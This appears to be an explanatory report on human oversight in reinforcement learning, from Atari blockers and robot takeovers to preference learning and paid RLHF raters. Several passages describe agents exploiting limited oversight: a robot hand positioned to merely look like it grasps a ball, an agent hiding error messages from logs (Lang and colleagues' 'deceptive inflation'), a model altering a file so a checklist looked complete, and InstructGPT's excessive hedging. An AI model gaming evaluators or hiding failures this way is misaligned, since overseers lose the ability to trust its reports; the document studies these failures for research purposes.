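total human time = time per frame × frames per disaster × disasters needed

In Pong, the person took an average of 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 was a disaster, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of disasters. The person's total time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

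The middle number was small only because the agent was still bad at avoiding the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames of practice, the agent had learned to stay away, and disasters became as rare as one frame in 100,000. If the experiment had started with such an agent, the person would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples, and would have spent nearly all of that time checking frames where nothing was wrong.

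Faster human reactions help only up to a point. Saunders and colleagues take 0.1 seconds as the least time in which a person can process a frame. At that speed, watching 100 million steps takes

0.1 × 100,000,000 = 10,000,000 seconds ≈ 2,800 hours

which is about 16 months of 40-hour weeks.

| Case | Seconds per frame | Frames | Hours of watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, as carried out | 0.8 | 19,920 | 4.4 |
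| Pong, with an agent that is already careful | 0.8 | 12 million | 2,700 |
| 100 million steps, at the fastest human pace | 0.1 | 100 million | 2,800 |
| 100 million steps, at the Pong pace | 0.8 | 100 million | 22,200 |

The researchers gave Montezuma's Revenge as an example of a harder game, where the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms. They estimated that algorithms of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all those rooms, and that a person would need at least a year to oversee that many frames. They concluded that their method would not scale to other Atari games, let alone richer environments.

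Slowing the game down doesn't solve this. It gives the person time to react, but the agent also gathers experience more slowly. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the Road Runner agent would have needed 148 days to reach the 16-millionth frame, where it found its corner. Many real tasks, such as driving on a road, can't be slowed down at all.

A better learner can make the problem worse, because it stops causing disasters sooner and so gives the person fewer examples per hour. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggested agents that look for disasters early, while someone is there to block them. They also suggested letting the person take breaks when the agent is far from danger. But the program that calls the person back must never miss a new kind of disaster, and that is close to the problem the Blocker was supposed to solve.

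Blocking at the last moment also fails when the fatal mistake came much earlier. *Look Before You Leap* has the system learn a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Before each move, the system uses this model to simulate the next few steps and checks them with a group of classifiers that imitate the human overseer. If they predict a disaster, a planner chooses another action while there is still time. In five simulated tasks, this method caused fewer disasters than the baselines, though its protection is limited by the accuracy of the simulation.

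### Taking over a robot's controls

A person supervising a physical robot usually takes the controls, gets the robot out of trouble and hands control back, rather than only blocking the bad action. This gives the robot an example of what to do as well as a sign that something was wrong, and it makes training much shorter.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, one leading system, and tests it on jobs such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard and fitting a timing belt over two pulleys. An operator first spends about five minutes collecting images of success and failure, from which a classifier learns to recognise a finished task. The operator then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times before the robot practises by itself. When the robot gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover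 from, the operator takes over with a hand-held controller.

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials for each of 12 separately trained skills. Most skills took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and the timing belt took 6. Robots that only imitated people succeeded about half the time on average, even though they received a similar number of demonstrations and corrections on most tasks.

The corrections made a large difference on two of the three tasks where Luo, Xu and colleagues tried leaving them out. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never assembled the car dashboard. It learned to flip an object in a pan perfectly well without corrections.

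These training times don't measure human labour directly, because they include the robot's own practice, scripted resets and pauses. The operator's share of the control also shrank as the robot improved, eventually to zero. But an operator who has to be ready to step in can hardly do anything else, so a two-hour session probably takes close to two hours of their attention.

Later researchers have used HIL-SERL as the system to beat, and in their hands it did much worse:

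| System | Who ran the test | Success | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL (2024) | Luo, Xu and colleagues | 100% on every skill | mostly 1 to 2.5 hours |
| HIL-SERL | Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* | 58% on average | 81 minutes on average |
| PACT (2026) | Liu and colleagues | 82.5% on average | 63 minutes on average |
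| HIL-SERL | Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL* | 0% to 17% | same update schedule as ReF-HIL |
| SiLRI (2025) | Luo, Wang and colleagues | 0% to 55% | same update schedule as ReF-HIL |
| ReF-HIL (2026) | Luo, Wang and colleagues | 92% to 100% | 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% |

The tests used different robots and tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. Researchers also tend to know their own method best and to spend more effort getting it to work. Still, a drop from 100% to 17% or less is large enough to suggest that HIL-SERL's original results depended a lot on the set-up, the time allowed or the skill of the operator. In the ReF-HIL tests, HIL-SERL did worse than the same kind of imitation method it had outperformed in 2024.

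Liu and colleagues report the share of time a person was in control, which is closer to a measure of labour. The operator controlled 47.1% of steps with HIL-SERL and 32.3% with their own method, PACT. If the steps were spread evenly over each session, the operator was in control for roughly 40 minutes per task with HIL-SERL and 24 minutes with PACT.

Robot training needs so little human time because it takes few steps. At ten commands a second, even ReF-HIL's slowest task reached 90% success in fewer than 40,000 steps, compared with 100 million in the Atari estimate. However, each of these sessions teaches one robot only one task. Researchers have also begun to use takeovers to refine large pretrained robot models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) mentions two such methods: ConRFT, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and HAPO, which uses human interventions to steer a model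 away from poor motions.

### Credit for a mistake that someone else fixed

Rescuing a robot can teach it the wrong lesson. Suppose a robot carrying a plug towards a socket drifts to one side, and the operator takes over and pushes the plug in. The attempt earns a reward of 1 because the task is complete, so the algorithm may treat the robot's drift as one of the causes of the success.

This happens through the value estimate, a prediction of the total discounted reward that will follow a given action in a given situation. The algorithm updates each action's estimate using its estimate for the next situation, so the value of success spreads back to earlier actions in the attempt. With a discount factor of 0.98, a sideways drift 20 steps before the end can receive a value of up to 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, even though it might have earned no reward without the operator. The policy then shifts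 towards actions with high estimates, so the robot drifts more often and needs more rescues. An estimate of 0.67 would be accurate if an operator were always there to rescue the robot, but the robot is meant to work alone.

In the Atari experiments, the agent received a penalty for every blocked action, so it could learn what the person objected to. HIL-SERL stores the operator's actions as extra training examples but does not penalize the actions that made the operator step in. Luo, Xu and colleagues warned operators against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, especially early in training. This advice is awkward to follow because robots most need long rescues when they are beginners. The researchers report that they started with long interventions themselves and moved to shorter ones as the robot improved.

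PACT tries to find the mistake and take back the undeserved credit. It first learns from the demonstrations to judge from camera images and the robot's position how far along a task is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If this measure falls shortly before a takeover, PACT marks the stretch from where the fall begins as suspect. At the moment of takeover, it compares the value estimates of two actions, the one the person took and the one the robot would have taken. The person's choice implies that the human action was better. If the robot's action has the higher estimate anyway, the difference between them measures the error:

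correction = value of robot's action − value of person's action (or 0, if that is negative)

PACT subtracts this correction from the training targets for the suspect stretch of actions. It subtracts the full amount at the end of the stretch and less towards the beginning, where it is less certain that the robot had already gone wrong. If the robot's action has an estimate of 0.7 and the person's has 0.5, the target for the last suspect action falls by 0.2 and the targets for the earlier ones fall by less.

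PACT subtracts nothing when the person's action has the higher estimate, even if both estimates are far too high. Its progress measure assumes that a good attempt advances steadily, so a sensible detour could look like a mistake. PACT also separately trains the policy to move towards the person's action and away from its own, so the rise from 58% to 82.5% can't all be due to better credit assignment.

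ReF-HIL partly addresses the problem by sorting the data. When an operator takes over and finishes the task, ReF-HIL adds only the operator's part of the attempt to its collection of successes. It uses these successes to estimate the value of good actions, and it pushes its estimates for up to ten robot actions before each takeover below that level. The operator can also mark a situation as unrecoverable, which directly gives it a low value. Without guidance from successful human examples, the success rate at routing two cables fell from 95% to 47%.

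Imitating the operator too closely also causes problems, because operators make mistakes. In the cable task, a version of ReF-HIL that was always pulled towards human-like actions had reached 45% success after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% for the normal version. Each version was trained only once for this comparison. *OHP-RL* (2026) also treats a takeover as a sign of what the operator prefers, not just as an example to copy, and reports that its robots needed less human intervention.

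### What the teacher's effort buys

Robot papers report success rates far more carefully than what the work is like for the person. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) screened 199 records on robots that learn from people and kept 20 that measured effects on both the robot and the person. Half of those 20 were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. The most common measure on the human side was how many pieces of feedback people gave. Five studies measured mental workload, and only one measured whether people felt safe.

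Coroiu and colleagues then ran a virtual reality experiment in which 44 people sorted crates in a workshop while a robot fetched and carried for them. Participants gave the robot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether it kept enough distance from others. Some could open the rating panel whenever they liked, while the rest had to answer a prompt after every third crate.

People who were prompted gave 9.2 ratings on average, compared with 5.2 from those who chose when to give them. The researchers found no credible difference in mental workload or in the time spent on each rating, and concluded that prompting produced more data without extra effort. That conclusion is a little generous, because if each rating takes about the same time in both groups, giving 9.2 ratings takes about three-quarters more time than giving 5.2, and a modest difference in workload could easily go undetected in a study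 of 44 people.

The extra ratings were also less informative. Of the prompted ratings, 93% were positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted ones, and the unprompted ratings matched people's later reports of how safe they had felt much more closely. Someone who opens the panel because a robot has just brushed past is rating a particular event, whereas a prompt arrives when the robot has probably done nothing wrong. In this experiment, the prompt also came just after a delivery, which may have put people in a good mood. No robot learned from these ratings, so it is still unknown whether fewer, better-timed ratings would train a better robot. Coroiu and colleagues also excluded four people who gave no feedback, and a robot that relies on unprompted feedback would have learned nothing from them.

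### When the corrections are wrong too

Most takeover methods assume that the operator knows a better action. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the person is sometimes wrong and that the programmer's scoring rule is wrong as well. Its method, ICoPro, uses both the person's corrections and the scoring rule, in the hope that their errors occur in different places.

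ICoPro repeats three phases. In the first, the agent plays, and a person reviews short stretches of the recording and may name a better action where the agent chose badly. In the second, the agent adjusts its value estimates until the person's actions usually have the highest values. In the third, it practises with the imperfect score while still trying to keep the values of the corrected actions above those of the alternatives by a fixed margin. For moments that nobody corrected, an earlier copy of the agent supplies the preferred action, which reduces the number of labels needed and keeps the agent from changing too abruptly.

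The person corrects at most 1% of the agent's steps. In the boxing game, the simulated teacher scored 66. ICoPro reached 62, compared with 2 for an agent that learned from the imperfect score alone and about 25 for the best agent that learned from corrections alone. Jiang and colleagues also replaced some of the corrections with random actions. ICoPro still performed well when fewer than a quarter were random, and when half were random it could do significantly better than the teacher.

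In tests with real people, the researchers used fewer than 500 corrections per task. In Seaquest, a submarine game whose score does not properly reward rescuing divers, the agent saved 3.2 divers per game, while the simulated teacher from the earlier tests saved 1.9. In a motorway simulation, ICoPro's agent crashed in 22% of drives, compared with 41% for an agent that only imitated the same corrections. ICoPro takes little of a person's time partly because they can review recordings instead of watching live, but on a real motorway this review would come too late to prevent the recorded crashes.

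## Judging a simulated robot from short video clips

People can compare recordings of a robot without being present while it moves or knowing a better action, as an operator who rescues a robot must. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used such comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs that practised for far longer than anyone could watch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, an early form of the RLHF that developers now use on language models. The training of a simulated hand with this method also became the standard example of feedback from a rater who sees too little.

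### Three to five seconds a choice

The rater watches two clips, both one to two seconds long, and picks the one in which better things happen. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. If the rater answers "can't tell", the system ignores the pair.

Three processes run at the same time. The agent practises to score highly on a reward model. The system sends the rater pairs of clips from this practice, favouring pairs for which several versions of the reward model make different predictions. It also keeps training the reward model to fit the rater's choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula from RLHF, with a clip's reward equal to the sum of the rewards for its moments. From comparisons of many clips that share some moments and differ in others, the reward model can learn which moments the rater liked.

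Most of the raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per choice on average, so the 700 comparisons for a typical robot task needed

700 × 3 seconds = 2,100 seconds = 35 minutes

at the fast end, and 700 × 5 = 3,500 seconds, or about 58 minutes, at the slow end. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, or roughly five hours.

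A person would have needed about 1,400 hours to watch all 50 million steps of an Atari agent's practice, even at a tenth of a second per step, the fastest pace that Saunders and colleagues thought possible. The clips in 5,500 comparisons contain 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the total.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari agent cost about $25. They concluded that asking people even less often would gain little. That conclusion depends on each comparison taking only four seconds, and comparing two long medical answers would take far longer.

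Shorter clips would not have saved much time, because raters needed a moment to understand even a brief scene. Longer clips each gave the reward model more information, but less per frame. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest length at which raters spent most of their effort watching the clip rather than working out what was happening.

### Where people did better than the scoring rule

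Each benchmark task already had a scoring rule written by a programmer. Christiano and colleagues hid this rule from the agent and used it afterwards to measure performance. They also tested a simulated rater that always preferred the clip that scored higher under the rule, which helps separate the method's limits from human raters' mistakes.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons came close to matching training directly on the true reward. Depending on the task, a comparison made by a person was between half as useful and just as useful as one made by a simulated rater. The exception was Ant, a walking robot, where people did significantly better than the simulated rater. The researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective.

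The Atari results were more mixed. In most of the seven games, human feedback did about as well as the same number of simulated comparisons or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated comparisons. In Space Invaders and Breakout, even agents trained on simulated comparisons never matched those trained on the true reward. In Q*bert, agents trained on human feedback failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than those trained on the true reward, which is given for overtaking other cars. An agent acting at random seldom overtakes another car, so the true reward gives it little to learn from. The human raters also preferred clips in which the agent was getting closer to other cars, so it could learn before it had overtaken any.

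Such encouragement had led agents in Knox and Stone's maze to go in circles instead of finishing. Christiano and colleagues removed the endings from their tasks, so the agent couldn't get more reward by delaying the end. They removed them, though, because an ending can reveal what the task is. If an attempt stops whenever the robot falls over, the agent can learn that falling matters without human feedback.

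The method also taught behaviours for which no scoring rule existed. A one-legged robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, which one researcher made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot had about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

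The results with human raters are less secure than those with simulated raters, because each comes from a single training run and one of the researchers did the rating on two of the eight robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues also removed a penalty in the original scoring rules for using too much force in the joints, because a rater can't see force in a clip. Their comparison with the true reward therefore covers only rewards that a rater can see. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, told The Register in 2017 that the results so far came only from very simple environments (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*).

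### Allowing for careless clicks

Because the plain Bradley-Terry formula makes no allowance for accidental clicks, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05

and its predictions always lie between 5% and 95%.

Suppose raters pick the wrong clip one time in twenty, even when clip A is obviously better. With the plain formula, the best-fitting difference in reward is about 2.9, however much better A is. With the allowance for error, the formula predicts a 95% preference for A when the difference is very large, so the reward model can learn a strong preference. If raters are wrong one time in ten, the allowance is too small, and it raises the best-fitting difference only from 2.2 to 2.8.

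The allowance also limits the effect of a single mistaken click. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores clip A 10 higher than clip B and the rater accidentally clicks B, the penalty is about 10 under the plain formula and about 3 with the allowance. The smaller penalty makes the mistake less likely to distort the model's other predictions.

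This deals with errors that are equally likely in either direction, but a rater who misjudges a certain kind of clip the same way every time looks like a rater with a firm preference.

### Comparisons collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons before training the agent, which would be convenient because raters would not be needed during training. In Pong, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

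The simulated rater made the comparisons in this test, so none of them were mistaken. But all the clips it compared showed an untrained agent moving more or less at random. Such an agent presumably misses the ball often and seldom wins a point, so the clips would contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and little about scoring. The reward model learned the part of the true reward that concerns missing, and the agent then became skilled enough to reach situations that were not in the early clips.

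The usual version of the method therefore keeps collecting comparisons as the agent improves. In the robot tasks, people made a quarter of the comparisons using clips of the untrained agent and the rest at a gradually slowing rate, so they had to be available at the right times during training. Progress on one robot task was irregular because a contractor did not keep to the schedule.

### The hand in front of the ball

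Collecting more comparisons doesn't help when the rater makes the same mistake each time. This was a risk with OpenAI's simulated robot hand, which was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

A flat image contains little information about depth, so a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around it. Once the agent had happened to reach such a position, raters could prefer those clips in good faith. The reward model would then give the position a high score, the agent would use it more often, and further comparisons would reinforce the score. Contractors on the other robot tasks had instructions to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", but that wouldn't have helped here, because raters would have believed they were witnessing a grasp.

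OpenAI did not report how its researchers noticed the trick, how often the hand used it or how well the hand grasped afterwards. The researchers could not have detected it from the training score, because a reward model that correctly predicts the raters' choices would give the fake grasp a high score. They needed information that the raters lacked, such as a view from another angle or the simulator's record of the positions of the hand and the object.

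The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The fix required no extra time from the raters, but it depended on someone knowing what information the clips lacked.

### Looking good and being good

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what an agent does. They were thinking more of assistants that browse the web or run software than of robots. A user who gives such an assistant a thumbs-up usually hasn't seen the pages it read or the commands it ran.

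In their model, the rater sees some evidence, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what probably happened. The rater then compares attempts by their expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF fits a reward function to these choices as though the rater had seen everything, so it rewards the agent for how good an attempt looks to the rater.

Every attempt thus has a true value and an apparent value. If the apparent value is higher, the difference is the overestimation error. If it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. Averaged over everything an agent does,

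apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the agent with the best possible one. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better than the best agent, and raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, the agent is actually worse than the best agent, but raters underestimate it less because it has sacrificed real value to make its work visible. For example, a doctoral student is overjustifying if they spend a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leave no time to discuss what to do next.

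Their main theorem is that if RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy isn't among those that look best, at least one of these failures must occur. The chosen policy looks better than the best one but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger than the best policy's. By the equation above, this requires either more overestimation, which here amounts to deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which amounts to overjustification.

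### A failure that leaves no trace in the log

One of Lang and colleagues' examples is an agent that installs software. It has already installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards, worth another 10. Suppose the attempt works half the time, and the agent loses 5 points if it fails. The agent can also add a few characters to its command to suppress error messages. If it hides a failure this way, it loses 6 points instead, because the user dislikes not being told about errors.

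The rater sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these are equally likely values the log at their average, −2.

| Agent's choice after the driver | Total if CUDA works | Total if CUDA fails | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try, with errors shown | 11 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
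| Try, with errors hidden | 11 | −5, but looks like −2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stop | – | – | 1 | −2 |

The best policy is to try the task and leave errors visible, but hiding the errors looks better to the rater, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide them. This is called deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and half the attempts fail, so the average overestimation is 1.5 points. The rater makes this error despite already assigning a 50% probability to a hidden failure. RLHF would favor leaving errors visible only if the rater put that probability above 5/6 (about 83%).

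Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always help. If installing CUDA works only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the driver and take its 1 point. But a rater who is 90% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA conceals a failure values stopping at −4.4. An attempt that hides nothing averages −2.5, which is worse than stopping but looks better to the rater. The agent therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, because stopping would look like hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues show that whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right choice.

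### Paying to look busy

In a second example, the agent has installed Python and can also install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The log shows errors but normally no message when an installation succeeds, so a success looks the same as if the agent had never tried. The agent can turn on detailed logging to prove that it succeeded, but the user finds the long log annoying.

Relative to stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5 points, a success with a long log 4, and a failure −1. The installation again works half the time. How the choices look depends on how far the rater trusts a silent log, meaning the probability the rater gives to a quiet success:

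| Agent's choice after Python | True average | Apparent average at 10% trust | Apparent average at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Don't install | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

A distrustful rater teaches the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants. Once the rater's trust reaches 30%, the agent learns instead to skip the job and take credit for it. No level of trust teaches it to install quietly, which is the right thing to do, because a quiet success looks exactly like doing nothing and a failure looks worse.

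### What the theorem takes for granted

Lang and colleagues assume a better rater than most real ones. Their rater weighs every possible explanation of the evidence by its probability and compares attempts by expected value, with some random variation in its choices. They also assume a single rater with fixed values and an unlimited number of comparisons. They call these assumptions unrealistic but expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

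They also assume that the same events always produce the same evidence, and that the agent can't write to the rater directly. An assistant that reports on its own work can, and may persuade even a rater who sees everything. The rater also doesn't know the agent's policy. A perfect reasoner who knew it could correctly estimate the policy's average value without watching anything, and neither failure would occur.

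The theorem doesn't show how large the loss will be. A limited view doesn't always cause a loss, because the policy that looks best is sometimes also the best. In the CUDA example with even odds of success, a rater who is more than 83% suspicious teaches the agent to behave correctly.

### Correcting for what the rater could not see

If the trouble is that RLHF attributes the rater's approval to the wrong events, one remedy is to attribute it to the events the rater believed in. Suppose the system knows that the rater trusts a silent NumPy log 10% of the time, and finds from comparisons that the rater values such a log at 0.5 points more than stopping. It can then solve for the value of a quiet success:

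0.1 × value of quiet success = 0.5, so value of quiet success = 5

This is the true figure, and with it the agent learns to install quietly. The calculation also needs the value of stopping after installing Python, which never appears in a log of its own. The system can work this out from attempts the rater sees clearly, by taking the value of installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy, and removing the penalty for the failure. It gets that penalty from attempts that failed before Python was installed.

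The same approach doesn't settle the CUDA example. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and the true value of both kinds of success is 10. If the rater considers them equally likely, values of 18 for success with errors suppressed and 2 for success without suppression would produce the same choices, since their average is still 10. An agent trained on those values would suppress errors every time, and more comparisons would not reveal the mistake.

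In general, two sets of values are indistinguishable if their differences average to zero under every belief the rater might form. Lang and colleagues call these differences the ambiguity. They prove that the comparisons determine the true value of every attempt, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, if and only if the ambiguity is zero. In that case, small errors in the system's model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the values it infers. When ambiguity remains, some of the values that fit the rater's choices can lead to even worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

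Lang and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with a simulated rater, using two versions of each example. Standard RLHF learned the wrong behaviour in all four cases. The corrected version learned the right behaviour in three of them, including both NumPy cases. The third was a CUDA case that was still ambiguous, and they attributed that success to luck.

These tests gave the system the rater's exact beliefs in a world with only a handful of possible histories. In practice, nobody has a list of a rater's exact beliefs. Beliefs differ from person to person, and people don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer.

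### Evidence from language models, and a possible repair

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects several experiments from 2024 in which agents benefited from an evaluator's mistaken beliefs. In one by Cloud and colleagues, a simulated overseer could not tell whether an agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad), and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, by Denison and colleagues, a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that a checklist appeared complete. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, real people overrated a model's answers and programs when they lacked the time or skill to check them.

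These experiments support the idea of deceptive inflation, but they don't test the theorem's assumptions or the proposed correction. In their review of earlier work, Lang and colleagues cite no comparable experiment on overjustification. *RLHS* (2025) extends the theoretical claim, arguing that RLHF goes wrong wherever people are significantly uncertain, including about what will happen next. For example, someone who rates advice before acting on it may not know whether it was good, even after reading all of it.

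Lang and Forré's own contribution is also theoretical. They replace beliefs about entire histories with beliefs about a few features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". If the system is given the rater's belief that the hand was holding the ball, it can credit the approval to holding the ball and give no credit to a hand that merely blocks the view. For this to work in general, the rater's beliefs across many clips must vary enough to separate the features. The rater must also notice each kind of fault at least sometimes, but need not notice it every time.

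Knowledge about the rater can make up for information the rater lacks. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand has to press a button on a grid of four squares, and the rater sees the grid only from below. When the hand and button are in the same column, the rater can't tell whether the hand is on the button or one square away from it. But if the system assumes that the rater values a scene the same whatever its orientation, a miss above or below the button must be worth the same as a miss to the side, which the rater can see. The system can then infer the value of a correct press.

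For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest using a large pretrained model to represent both what happened and what the rater believes. One option is to prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, and another is to use an earlier, less capable version of it. Either way, the model would have to miss the same things the rater misses. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, because a model that can imitate what a person says may still represent the truth internally.

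## Paid raters for chat assistants: agreement, bias and price

People who judged clips of simulated robots needed only a few seconds per choice. A rater for a chat assistant may have to read several long answers, guess what the user wanted and check claims about law or chemistry. Companies have to decide whom to hire, which qualities to tell raters to favor and how many raters to pay to judge each answer. OpenAI and Meta described these choices in unusual detail for InstructGPT and Llama 2.

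### OpenAI's forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes a team of about 40 contractors hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, for which OpenAI looked for a score of 6 out of 7, and named the cultural groups and topics for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI used these criteria to guide its selection but made the final choice subjectively.

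OpenAI could not, for legal reasons, hire raters by demographic background, and the question about cultural groups partly made up for this. In an anonymous survey, 22% of the raters who answered were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Only 19 people, about half the team, answered, so these figures may not describe the whole team.

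For each prompt, a rater scored between four and nine answers and then ranked them. Ranking saves reading time because it gives a comparison for every pair of answers. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the 33,000 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which OpenAI dropped. These comparisons are less informative than the same number of separate ones, because a rater who misjudges one of nine answers can get eight pairs wrong. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely and predicted new choices less well. Training on all the pairs from a prompt together fixed this.

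The feedback depended on the instructions as well as the raters. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but in the final evaluations to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, the two qualities it said it really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from labels based on different priorities from those used to judge the final model.

OpenAI also told raters to reward humility about what is uncertain. It suspected that this was why InstructGPT hedged too much, for example by claiming that nobody can accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Raters could have caused this fault by following their instructions. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were partly aligning the model to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room.

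The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, from the same suppliers but without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test evidently did not make raters more consistent with one another, although the groups may have differed in other ways. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so this level of disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless.

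OpenAI hired the second group to find out whether InstructGPT would also please people whose judgements had not trained it. A model can score well by exploiting the quirks of a particular group of raters, which is why the researchers in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" that they had used Scale AI's raters both to train a model and to test it. They agreed with those raters on only 38% of choices about the sentiment of a text and 46% of choices about summaries, which made it hard to tell poor work from honest disagreement. These figures aren't comparable with the 73%, because agreement also depends on how many options a rater has.

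### Meta's 1.4 million comparisons

Meta collected far more data. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, which arrived in 14 weekly batches. At five minutes each, they would have taken about 118,000 hours, or 211 people working full time for 14 weeks.

Candidates had to pass four tests. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading and writing. The second and third checked whether they shared Meta's views on sensitive topics and on the quality of answers. To pass the third, they had to match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the fourth, they wrote answers to at least six prompts. Tests like these produce consistent labels, but they can't remove the team's own biases, because candidates pass by agreeing with the team.

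Each rater wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model and chose one. The rater then said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). This recovers some of the strength of feeling that a plain comparison loses. During training, Meta subtracted a margin m from the difference in reward:

penalty = −log(logistic(R(chosen) − R(rejected) − m))

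The margin was large when the rater saw a big difference between the answers and small when they were close. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other. With no margin, the penalty is about 0.13. With a margin of 1, the difference counts as only 1 point, the penalty rises to about 0.31, and training pushes the two scores further apart. Meta found that the margin helped on pairs with a clear winner, but a larger margin made the reward model worse on pairs of similar answers.

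The reward models predicted strong preferences well and weak ones barely better than a coin toss:

| Rater's description of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model matched the rater | Safety model matched the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

As Llama 2 improved, raters more often had to choose between two good answers, and the share of near-ties rose sharply. Each comparison therefore gave the reward model less information, though raters still had to read both answers. Meta couldn't just reuse the early comparisons because, as in Pong, they didn't cover the improved model's new behavior.

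Meta also left out every safety comparison in which a rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer the safer answer.

To compare Llama 2 with rival assistants, Meta had three people rate each pair of answers. It measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that removes the agreement expected by chance and gives partial credit for near misses. The values ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and were lowest when the two assistants were about equally good. Two people choosing at random between two options agree half the time, so a simple correction for chance turns the 73% agreement among OpenAI's raters into (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46. The comparison is rough because Meta's raters used a seven-point scale, so it doesn't show that they were as consistent as OpenAI's.

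### What companies have published since

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta developed the method further. Meta collected new comparisons in six rounds, each time with answers from its latest models. Raters could also edit the answer they preferred, which gave the reward model a third, better answer to learn from. Meta reviewed the data and sent raters feedback on their work.

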